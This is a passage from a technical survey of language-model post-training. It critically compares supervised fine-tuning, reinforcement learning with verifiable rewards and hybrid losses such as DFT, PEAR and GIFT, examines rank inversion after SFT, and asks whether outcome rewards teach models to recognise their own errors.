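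In another test, Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones, and the average fell only slightly, from 43.7 to 43.4. This evidence is weaker than it looks because about 90% of the wrong solutions stayed in the data.

The result has other limitations. The wrong solutions added about 7,000 problems that the model had never solved during RL, so the student saw more kinds of problem as well as more errors. The solutions that helped also came from a model that GRPO had already penalised for its mistakes, so some of the benefit of those penalties may have reached the student through the text. And the tests measured accuracy in other subjects, not whether the student could tell a correct answer from a near-miss. The result still counts against the strong claim that SFT fails to transfer because it lacks negative examples, but it doesn't show whether penalties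 would have helped more.

### Answer format in the transfer scores

MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question, contributes more than any other benchmark to RL's measured transfer. RL raised the score from 9.2 to 45.7. Guessing would give about 10, so the base model's score is suspicious. The SFT scores are more suspicious. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1, probably because most of its answers were in a form that the scoring program could not read.

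Hou and colleagues do not discuss this, but their individual scores allow a rough check. The table shows the averages for the runs with one solution per problem, with and without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+.

| Model | All 12 benchmarks | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, solutions from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
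| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

Without two tests on which SFT did badly, RL's lead over the best SFT model shrinks from 3.7 points to about a quarter of a point, before any matching of rollouts. Leaving out those tests favors SFT, and answering in the expected form is a real skill, but it isn't what people mean when they say that reasoning transfers. Lyu found the same problem in another RLVR-trained version of this base model.

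It also complicates the explanation for why more data helped. Hou and colleagues argue that larger datasets cover more of the rare solution methods, such as colouring arguments, and that these methods carry over to other subjects. They had a language model label the methods, and trained a control model on data without the rarer ones. On MMLU-Pro, the control used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. The model trained on the full range of methods used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. Use rose by a fifth while the number of correct answers using these methods nearly tripled, so something besides the choice of method must have improved. Format is an obvious candidate, but Hou and colleagues give only averages for the larger datasets, so this can't be checked.

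### SFT as a policy gradient

Other researchers keep the demonstrations and change the loss. The best-known proposal comes from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, who rewrite SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. For one prompt $x$ with demonstration $y^*$, the SFT gradient is $-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. This equals a sum over all possible answers in which every term but one is zero. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples:

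$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The policy gradient in RL has the same form, with the reward $r(x,y)$ in place of the fraction. SFT therefore acts like RL that gives the demonstration a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ and every other answer a reward of zero. On the prime-number prompt, 23 has a probability of 0.30 and would get a reward of 3.3. A demonstrated answer with a probability of 0.01 would get a reward of 100.

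Wu and colleagues blame this inverse weighting for unstable training and poor generalisation. The instability claim is doubtful. A model would sample an answer with a probability of 0.01 only about once in a hundred tries, so its reward of 100 averages out to 1. SFT doesn't sample at all, and its gradient on the answer's logit has a size of 0.99 in this case and can never exceed 1. The algebra does imply that SFT pushes hardest on the text to which the model assigns the lowest probability, whereas RL mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write.

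Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), takes one line of code. It multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token:

$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(\pi_t)\,\log\pi_t$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the probability of the demonstration's $t$-th token, and sg ("stop gradient") makes the software treat the factor as a constant. Since the gradient of $\log\pi_t$ is $\nabla\pi_t/\pi_t$, the factor cancels the denominator, and the gradient of the loss is $-\nabla\pi_t$. DFT therefore maximises the probability of each demonstrated token, while SFT maximises its logarithm.

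When the demonstration is 23, DFT shrinks the whole SFT step to 30% of its size. This exactly equals the expected RLVR update for a verifier that accepts only 23. DFT therefore uses RL's weighting without its verifier, and the correct answer 29 still counts as wrong.

The new weighting also sharpens the model's output distribution. If 70% of demonstrations answered 23 and 30% answered 29, cross-entropy would be lowest when the model gave the two answers in the same proportions, whereas DFT's loss would be lowest when it always answered 23. Dhanakshirur and colleagues' entropy penalty has a similar sharpening effect.

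### Results and criticism of Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 NuminaMath problems. The table shows the average accuracy of three of these models on five mathematics benchmarks. It also includes one training run on OpenR1-Math, a dataset of better solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and data | Base | SFT | DFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
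| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, OpenR1-Math | 15.9 | 29.2 | 38.2 |

DFT also helped with code. On HumanEval, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%.

Later researchers have questioned the baseline. Ren and colleagues point out that the training data was of uneven quality, which fits the poor results of their own NuminaMath runs. The last two rows of the table support this. Better data improved plain SFT nearly as much as DFT did on the poor data, although the run with better data also made three passes instead of one. With the better data, DFT still added nine points. Lin and colleagues argue more broadly that changing the data can close much of the gap that others attribute to the loss.

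Another problem is that Wu and colleagues sampled every answer at a temperature of 1.0, which favours any method that sharpens a model. At that setting, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.1% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model with tuned settings, only four points below the 68.2% it reached after DFT. Lowering the temperature might therefore produce much of DFT's gain without any training.

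The theory also does not fully explain the method's success. The derivation concerns the probability of a whole answer, but weighting by that probability left the average at 15.8, no better than the base model. This weighting removes almost all of the loss, because a 200-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability of less than one in a billion. Only weighting by token, which Wu and colleagues adopted for numerical stability, worked well.

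Like RL, DFT is poor at teaching a model to produce answers it hardly ever gives. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues report this themselves and recommend ordinary SFT for learning facts.

### Methods between SFT and RL

Two other methods use part of RLVR. In filtered self-training, the model samples solutions, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. In on-policy distillation, the student also writes the text, but a stronger teacher model supplies probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's without needing a verifier.

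Suppose that on the prime-number prompt, the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.50 to 23, 0.48 to 29, and 0.01 to each of the two wrong answers. With a learning rate of 1, one average step of each method changes the logits as follows.

| Method | 23 | 29 | 27 (near-miss) | "Tuesday" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on 23 | +0.70 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| DFT on 23 | +0.21 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
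| Filtered self-training | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| RLVR | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| On-policy distillation | +0.57 | +0.45 | −0.92 | −0.09 |

Filtered self-training never penalises any answer, but its first step has the same direction as RLVR's and is twice as large. Its eventual target is also the policy closest to the starting model among those that always answer correctly. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's low forgetting to this target. The methods diverge later because RLVR keeps drawing new samples from the updated model, while the simplest form of filtered self-training keeps using the old ones.

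Wu and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They sampled four solutions to each of 100,000 problems and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Plain SFT on these solutions raised the average score from 15.9 to 24.0, about half the gain from GRPO, which reached 32.0. SFT on the same solutions with DFT's weights reached 35.4. So training on a fixed set of correct samples can match or beat RL in mathematics if the loss sharpens the model enough. The earlier caveat about temperature also applies here.

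*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) provides a cleaner test of whose text to imitate. It fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with one solution per problem, correct where possible, written either by the model itself or by Qwen3-8B. Both cases used ordinary cross-entropy loss and were run with three random seeds.

| Test | Own solutions | Teacher's solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 70.6% | 69.4% |
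| MATH-500, 64 attempts | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 11.1% | 8.7% |
| AIME 2024, 64 attempts | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| IFEval | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.3% | 61.0% |

Training on the model's own solutions gave slightly better accuracy on a single attempt and preserved general skills better, though not on every test. Training on the teacher's solutions tended to help more with many attempts, presumably by showing the model approaches it would not have tried. Most of these differences are small, and those at 64 attempts are within the variation between seeds.

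The same experiment tested Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning, which reduces the loss on tokens where the student confidently predicts a different one. Applied to the teacher's solutions, it lowered the IFEval score further, to 33.8%. Changing the training text worked better. The researchers generated solutions from a blend of the two models that relied more on the teacher where the student was uncertain, and training on solutions from one such blend gave 70.9% on MATH-500 and 42.0% on IFEval.

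### The divergence in on-policy distillation

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) explain in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that switching from SFT to on-policy distillation usually changes both who writes the text and how training measures the distance between the teacher and the student. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which is large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher would write. On-policy distillation commonly minimises the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the student writes something the teacher would not. The last row of the table of logits uses reverse KL, and the near-miss 27 accounts for most of the distance there.

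For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman prove that a fully trained student's average entropy equals its training loss, which is the teacher's entropy plus the remaining divergence. A student that can't quite match its teacher is therefore more uncertain than the teacher. The result doesn't show where the extra probability goes, but some of it can go to wrong answers, so imperfect imitation can also leave near-misses likely in this way. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy instead. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments with language models, the lower entropy of on-policy distillation came from the reverse KL and not from the student writing its own text. Some apparent benefits of on-policy training may therefore come from the choice of divergence.

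### What each comparison isolates

Unlike SFT, RLVR trains on the model's own samples, penalizes errors, and scores whole answers. None of the comparisons in this section isolates any one of these three differences.

| Comparison | Difference it bears on | What else changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varied prompts or reasoning (Lin and colleagues) | none | the content of the demonstrations |
| Better solutions, longer training (Ren and colleagues) | none | solution style, teacher, training length |
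| DFT and SFT on the same demonstrations (Wu and colleagues) | none | the weight on each token |
| Solutions from the RL-trained model or from Qwen3-14B (Hou and colleagues) | own samples | one source has been improved by RL on these problems |
| Own or teacher's solutions (*Learning What to Imitate*) | own samples | the teacher is a stronger model |
| Filtered self-training and GRPO (Wu and colleagues) | penalties | GRPO also draws new samples as it trains |
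| On-policy distillation and RLVR | marks for whole answers | a teacher replaces the verifier |

The first three rows still matter, because changes unrelated to RL moved scores by as much as the published gaps between SFT and RL. Of the three differences, training on the model's own samples is the best supported, mainly as a way to preserve existing skills.

No one has tested whether penalizing wrong solutions helps a model improve in other subjects. Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of penalties in mathematics, and Shenfeld and colleagues isolated their effect on forgetting. Hou and colleagues' 138,264 solutions would suit such a test. One copy of the base model would imitate the wrong solutions, as theirs did, a second would ignore them, and a third would be penalized for them. A similar experiment is needed for the effect of marking whole answers, with the same verifier marking either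 each step or only the final answer.

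## Can reinforcement learning repair a model after supervised fine-tuning?

Most developers run SFT before RLVR, so it matters how much of SFT's damage RLVR can undo. RLVR can often undo part of the damage, as long as the model still produces some correct answers for the verifier to reward. If SFT has made wrong answers nearly certain, RLVR has few correct answers to reinforce, and the checkpoint that scores best after SFT can end up the worst after RL.

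### Certainty about a wrong answer

The hypothetical last-digit network learned from 23 to prefer 33 as a prime between 30 and 40. Suppose more SFT raises the probability of 33 to 0.98 and leaves 0.01 for each of the correct answers, 31 and 37. In 85% of groups, all eight rollouts will be 33, and the model will learn nothing from them. If 33 had a probability of 0.60 instead, 98% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers. At 0.98, even with 32 rollouts per group, 52% of groups would still contain only 33.

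If the model were equally certain of the correct answer, 31, there would be nothing to repair. Entropy is equally low in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether a model is stuck on a wrong answer or has the right one.

### Better after SFT, worse after RL

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on solutions to 5,000 programming problems and saved five checkpoints, the first after one pass through the data and the last after six. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, using eight rollouts per problem, and tested it on 40 programming problems. The table shows averages over three training runs. Entropy is in nats and is measured only at the point where the answer begins.

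| Passes of SFT | Entropy | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@10 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 66.3% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 67.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 70.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the most SFT had the best scores before RL and the worst afterwards, a reversal that Aphale and Liu call rank inversion. The size of the reversal is uncertain because two tests gave different results. The gap between the first and last checkpoints is 32.5 points in the highest scores during RL, which were measured with 20 samples per problem, but 4.4 points in the final scores, which came from a separate test with 128. The last checkpoint also scored higher in the final test than at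 its measured peak during RL, so the two tests must differ in more than the number of samples. In the 128-sample test, RL lowered pass@10 at every checkpoint.

Aphale and Liu think that long SFT makes the rollouts nearly identical, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare. Their own results don't fit this explanation well. At its lowest point in one run, the last checkpoint had a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@10 of 17.6%. If it had been writing nearly the same program each time, nine more attempts would hardly have helped. That pass@10 is close to 18.3%, the maximum possible with an average success rate of 2.0%, so the model was failing about equally often on almost every problem. Most groups probably had uniform rewards by then because the model had become bad at the whole task, rather than because its rollouts lacked variety.

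Two attempted remedies failed. A KL penalty during RL lowered the peak for both the first and the last checkpoint. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give every token in its vocabulary a little probability, raised the last checkpoint's pass@1 before RL to 60.0%, but its pass@10 during RL never exceeded 21.4%. Most tokens make no sense in any given place, so the extra variety was nonsense.

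The inversion did not appear in a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its four checkpoints started with a pass@1 of 35% to 41%, and RL raised the pass@10 of each by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) provides much broader evidence, from hundreds of models and seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B's accuracy after SFT kept improving for up to four passes through the same data, but its accuracy after RL stopped rising after two. Training on the shortest solutions improved scores quickly during SFT but led to lower scores after RL than training on randomly chosen solutions. With Qwen3-4B-Base, repeated SFT raised the score before RL but lowered it afterwards.

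### Recovery of lost skills

Chu and colleagues compared further SFT with RL from one shared checkpoint. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan et al., 2025) repeated their card-game experiment but started RL from many points along the SFT run. The Llama model's accuracy under the new card values peaked around checkpoint 140, then declined while its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. RL recovered part of the lost accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. RL rarely raised accuracy above the early SFT peak.

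They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a public set of mathematics solutions, then applied RL with DAPO. The early checkpoint in the table is the one with the best average on six tests outside mathematics.

| Test | Early SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
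| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |

On average, RL raised scores by 3.5 points after SFT had lowered them by 4.2, but only some of this gain was "healing", because more than half of it came from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, where SFT had done little damage. The instruction-following score, which had fallen the most, barely changed. A 3-billion-parameter model regained 1.6 of the 4.4 points it had lost.

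The early peak is a hard standard for RL to match, because Jin and colleagues chose that checkpoint by its scores on these same tests. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask can't choose a checkpoint this way.

Recovery is not guaranteed either. In *GIFT*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on mathematics solutions and then trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method. On four tests outside mathematics and code, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 55.4% to 59.8% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 50.1% to 47.0%.

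### PEAR

If RL can repair only part of the damage SFT does, it makes sense to change SFT so that it does less damage. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a student trains on the teacher's text in SFT but on its own text in RL. A demonstration may open with a step that only works if a difficult argument follows. A student that learns the opening step but can't produce the argument will get stuck after that step during RL.

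Their method, PEAR, therefore weights each token's SFT loss by how likely the student is to write the rest of the demonstration:

$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_\beta$ is the teacher that wrote the demonstration, $T$ is the demonstration's length, and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.999. Suppose two tokens remain, and the teacher gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The product of the ratios is then (0.3 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.08. In practice, Zhang and colleagues limit each token's ratio to between 0.92 and 1.35, so two unlikely tokens lower the weight only to about 0.85. The weight becomes very small only before a long stretch of text that the student is unlikely to write.

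DFT also favours likely text, but it bases each token's weight on that token alone. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token only by its own ratio, accuracy after RL was lower than with plain SFT for three of four Qwen3 models. PEAR improved accuracy after RL for all four.

In one experiment, the SFT data were logic puzzles solved by Qwen3-8B, while RL and the final test used puzzles from a different collection. All scores were measured after GRPO.

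| Base model | No SFT | Plain SFT | PEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

Even plain SFT was far better than none here, despite the mismatch. In mathematics, PEAR raised the average after RL by 4 to 6 points for three models and by 25 points for a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The 25-point gain is misleading. On AIME 2024, this model scored 1% after plain SFT and RL and 14% after PEAR and RL, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 28.7% before either step. Different test settings may explain some of the gap, but PEAR probably prevented some of the damage rather than improving the model.

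Replacing half of the demonstrations with wrong solutions, and training the model to avoid them, gave a further gain after RL. So penalizing errors before RL can be useful.

### Softer targets

Zhao and colleagues blame the one-hot target, with all its probability on the demonstrated token. RL then often penalises movement away from the SFT model, and the penalty is severe for any answer whose probability SFT has driven close to zero. GIFT replaces the one-hot target with the base model's own distribution, in which it adds a constant $\beta$ to the demonstrated token's logit:

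$$q(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}$$

On the prime-number prompt, $\beta=2$ gives a target of 76% for 23, 14% for 27, 7% for 29 and 3% for "Tuesday". Unlike label smoothing, this keeps the alternatives in their original proportions. It preserves the near-miss 27 to the same degree as the correct answer 29, so RL has to separate them.

The models were trained on 10,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and then with one pass of GRPO on 10,000 other problems. The scores are averages over six mathematics and programming benchmarks.

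| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL only | 53.9 | 26.3 |
| SFT only | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| SFT with label smoothing, then RL | 53.0 | 30.8 |
| DFT, then RL | 50.9 | 31.3 |
| GIFT, then RL | 59.6 | 39.1 |

RL added nothing after plain SFT. GIFT's advantage is clear in the averages, but the explanation for it is doubtful. The best results came with $\beta=20$ for Qwen and $\beta=10$ for Llama. At $\beta=20$, the target for 23 is within about five billionths of 1, so it is effectively one-hot. Even a token with a base probability of one in ten million would get a target of 98%. Consistent with this, the KL divergence between the base model and the SFT model fell only from 0.400 to 0.391 in the trained Qwen models. Zhao and colleagues also chose $\beta$ using a pilot that measured accuracy after RL, which favours GIFT somewhat.

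A simpler approach is to change which demonstrations the model sees. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) drops solutions that the model already fits, so that training concentrates on the rest. At matched settings, its pass@16 was almost always at least as high as that of ordinary SFT, though its pass@1 was slightly lower. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared SFT on 200,000 varied solutions with SFT on the same number of similar ones. After identical RL, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 1.5 to 7.4 points higher with the varied set at all fifteen difficulty levels, five of which were harder than anything in training.

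### When SFT helps later RL

SFT helps most when the base model can hardly do the task. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), 30 steps of RL raised a base model from 21.7% to 24.9% on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. After one, two and three passes of SFT on solutions by strong teachers, the same RL brought it to 43.0%, 47.1% and 48.7%. Each additional pass improved the score after RL, which is the opposite of rank inversion. SFT also teaches the output format that a verifier needs. In *ACLArena* (2026), RL without SFT first made valid outputs rarer on search tasks.

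The harm from longer SFT in Kang and colleagues' experiments therefore came from repeating examples after the model had learned what it could from them, not from longer training in itself. Some repetition was useful, since two passes through half the data usually beat one pass through all of it, both before and after RL.

SFT can also be so effective that RL adds almost nothing. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT raised the average reward on hard tasks from 30.9% to 82.8%, and that GRPO then added 0.2 points. GRPO applied directly to the base model added 1.6 points. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) tested how well models turn written problems into optimization programs. RL slightly improved only three of its eight SFT checkpoints, all three undertrained.

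The effect of RL also depends on the type of task. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026) measured the effect of RL after SFT on an agent that calls software tools. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on single calls, rose by 2.8 on tasks with several steps, and rose by 13.3 when the agent had to notice that the user had left out necessary information. Demonstrations can easily teach the syntax of a call, but trial and error may better teach an agent when not to make one. The researchers sorted the tasks into types after seeing the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

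Sometimes the choice of SFT barely affects how well a model performs after RL. In *PRIOR* (2026), three SFT versions of a tool-using model scored 59.3%, 47.4% and 43.5%. After RL they scored 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2%.

Several research groups have proposed replacing the separate SFT and RL stages with a combined method. Yu and colleagues cite a study that traced some of the gains reported for these methods to bugs in the training software. With the bugs fixed, plain SFT followed by RL did best.

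### Predicting the result before RL

A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half of the time. RL can't improve the first model because all the answers sampled for a given problem get the same reward. The second model usually produces both correct and incorrect answers to the same problem, so RL can reinforce the correct ones. Pass@8 distinguishes the two models, since it is 50% for the first and 99.6% for the second.

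Kang and colleagues therefore tested pass@64 as a predictor, along with cross-entropy on demonstrations held out from SFT. The table shows how well each measurement predicted the ranking of the SFT checkpoints by accuracy after RL, where 1 means it predicted the ranking perfectly.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out cross-entropy | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
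| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@1 is useful, but pass@64 was better in every comparison. Held-out cross-entropy takes less compute to measure, but it can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets, because some datasets are harder to predict than others. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training* (2025) similarly recommends switching to RL when this loss has levelled off or has just begun to rise.

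Neither measurement works everywhere. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of these tests because its accuracy after RL hardly depended on the SFT. Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k did not always rank different SFT losses correctly. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, pass@64 varied only between 89.7% and 93.2%, too little to be of much use.

Aphale and Liu instead recommend entropy, which had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the highest pass@10 during RL. But both quantities changed with the amount of SFT, so the number of passes alone would have predicted the result well. Their proposed warning threshold of 0.18 nats also flags the checkpoint they recommend using, which came after 1.9 passes and had the best final score. Entropy ten steps into RL was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.82.

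*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026) suggests comparing an agent's sampled answers with its greedy ones. In its experiments with a small web agent, RL after SFT helped only if the agent already did better when sampling than when always taking its most likely action.

Pass@k at a large $k$, measured on problems like those planned for RL, is the best supported of these predictors, though nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and two models. Kang and colleagues suggest using pass@k to rank the candidates. A developer who needs to predict the final score can run RL on a few candidates and fit a line to the results.

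## Does an outcome reward teach a model to recognise errors and reason soundly?

RLVR makes right answers more likely, but a model could improve without being able to recognise a wrong answer or reason soundly. In most experiments so far, both abilities improved reliably only when training targeted them.

### Planted errors

A model might detect an error internally without showing it in its answer. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested for this in 13 checkpoints from the RLVR stage of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. They took GSM8K problems that the model had solved and put an error in an early step of each solution by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operator or rescaling a result. The model then wrote the rest of the solution. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, to distinguish solutions with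 an inserted error from those without one.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen damaged solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the errors that added 3, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. The model's accuracy with one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over the same period. The results for the other two types of error were equally flat.

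A flat line could also mean that the method is too weak to detect changes. As a positive control, Bangera and Gupta used the same method to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The AUROC was 0.93 at the final answer token but close to 0.5 at the reasoning steps. Training therefore changed the activations mainly where the model states its answer.

The experiment tested one small model on one kind of task, and a gain of 3.3 points might come with an internal change too small to detect. The model had already been through SFT, preference training and 200 steps of RLVR before the first checkpoint, so the experiment can't compare RLVR with SFT or show what the earliest RLVR steps did. In a second analysis with more data, the AUROC at the best layer averaged 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than the model's own near-misses.

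RLVR does change other internal features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that training on easy problems strengthened features associated with direct answers and weakened those associated with deliberation. Medium-difficulty problems strengthened features for both calculation and multi-step reasoning.

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. If a model already represents errors well, the more important test is whether it can report them when asked.

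### Judging one's own solutions

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, trained Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 mathematics problems and then asked each model to mark its own solutions. One version learned only to solve problems. Another also practised judging. After each batch of solutions, it predicted the verifier's mark for some of them and earned a reward for each correct prediction. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, first for solving and then for judging.

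| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.1% / 20.2% | 14.1% / 25.3% | 17.5% / 50.5% |
| SFT | 3.6% / 11.7% | 5.2% / 13.1% | 11.3% / 40.0% |
| RLVR on solving | 24.0% / 26.8% | 32.5% / 35.8% | 41.7% / 46.6% |
| RLVR on solving and judging | 24.4% / 74.5% | 33.5% / 74.3% | 42.9% / 69.2% |

After RLVR on solving, judging scores rose in the two smaller models and fell in the largest. Each model judged its own solutions, so training also changed the solutions being judged. A model that approved everything it wrote would get a judging score equal to its solving score, and after RLVR on solving, the judging scores are only 3 to 5 points above the solving scores. These models probably approved nearly all their solutions, and the smaller ones scored better than before mainly because more of their solutions were right. This fits the observation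 in *FABSVer* (2026) that RLVR-trained models tend to judge their own wrong solutions as correct.

The high scores in the last row need the same check. The smallest model was wrong 75.6% of the time, so it could have scored up to 75.6% by rejecting every solution, slightly more than the 74.5% it achieved. The larger models could have scored at most 66.5% and 57.1% this way. They beat those figures by 8 and 12 points, which is better evidence that they learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

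### Judging the same solutions

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had every model judge solutions from the same outside model, so the test was the same for all of them. They started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and trained one copy to solve problems and another only to judge its own solutions. The judge's training data contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that always gave the same verdict could earn at most half the reward.

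| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training to solve problems had no effect on the smallest model's judging, worsened the middle-sized model's, and improved the largest model's almost as much as training to judge did. These mixed results only partly support their conclusion that learning to solve problems does not improve judging.

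More surprisingly, models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve problems. At 7 billion parameters, the judge-trained model also used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned when a check was needed. As evidence, they report that when the models were given partly written solutions with planted mistakes, the judge-trained model recovered more often than the others.

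However, the solver may be a weak baseline. The 7-billion-parameter solver scored 70.9% on MATH-500, while Liu and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same model without further training. Different test settings could explain some of this gap, but it is unclear how much either kind of training improved solving.

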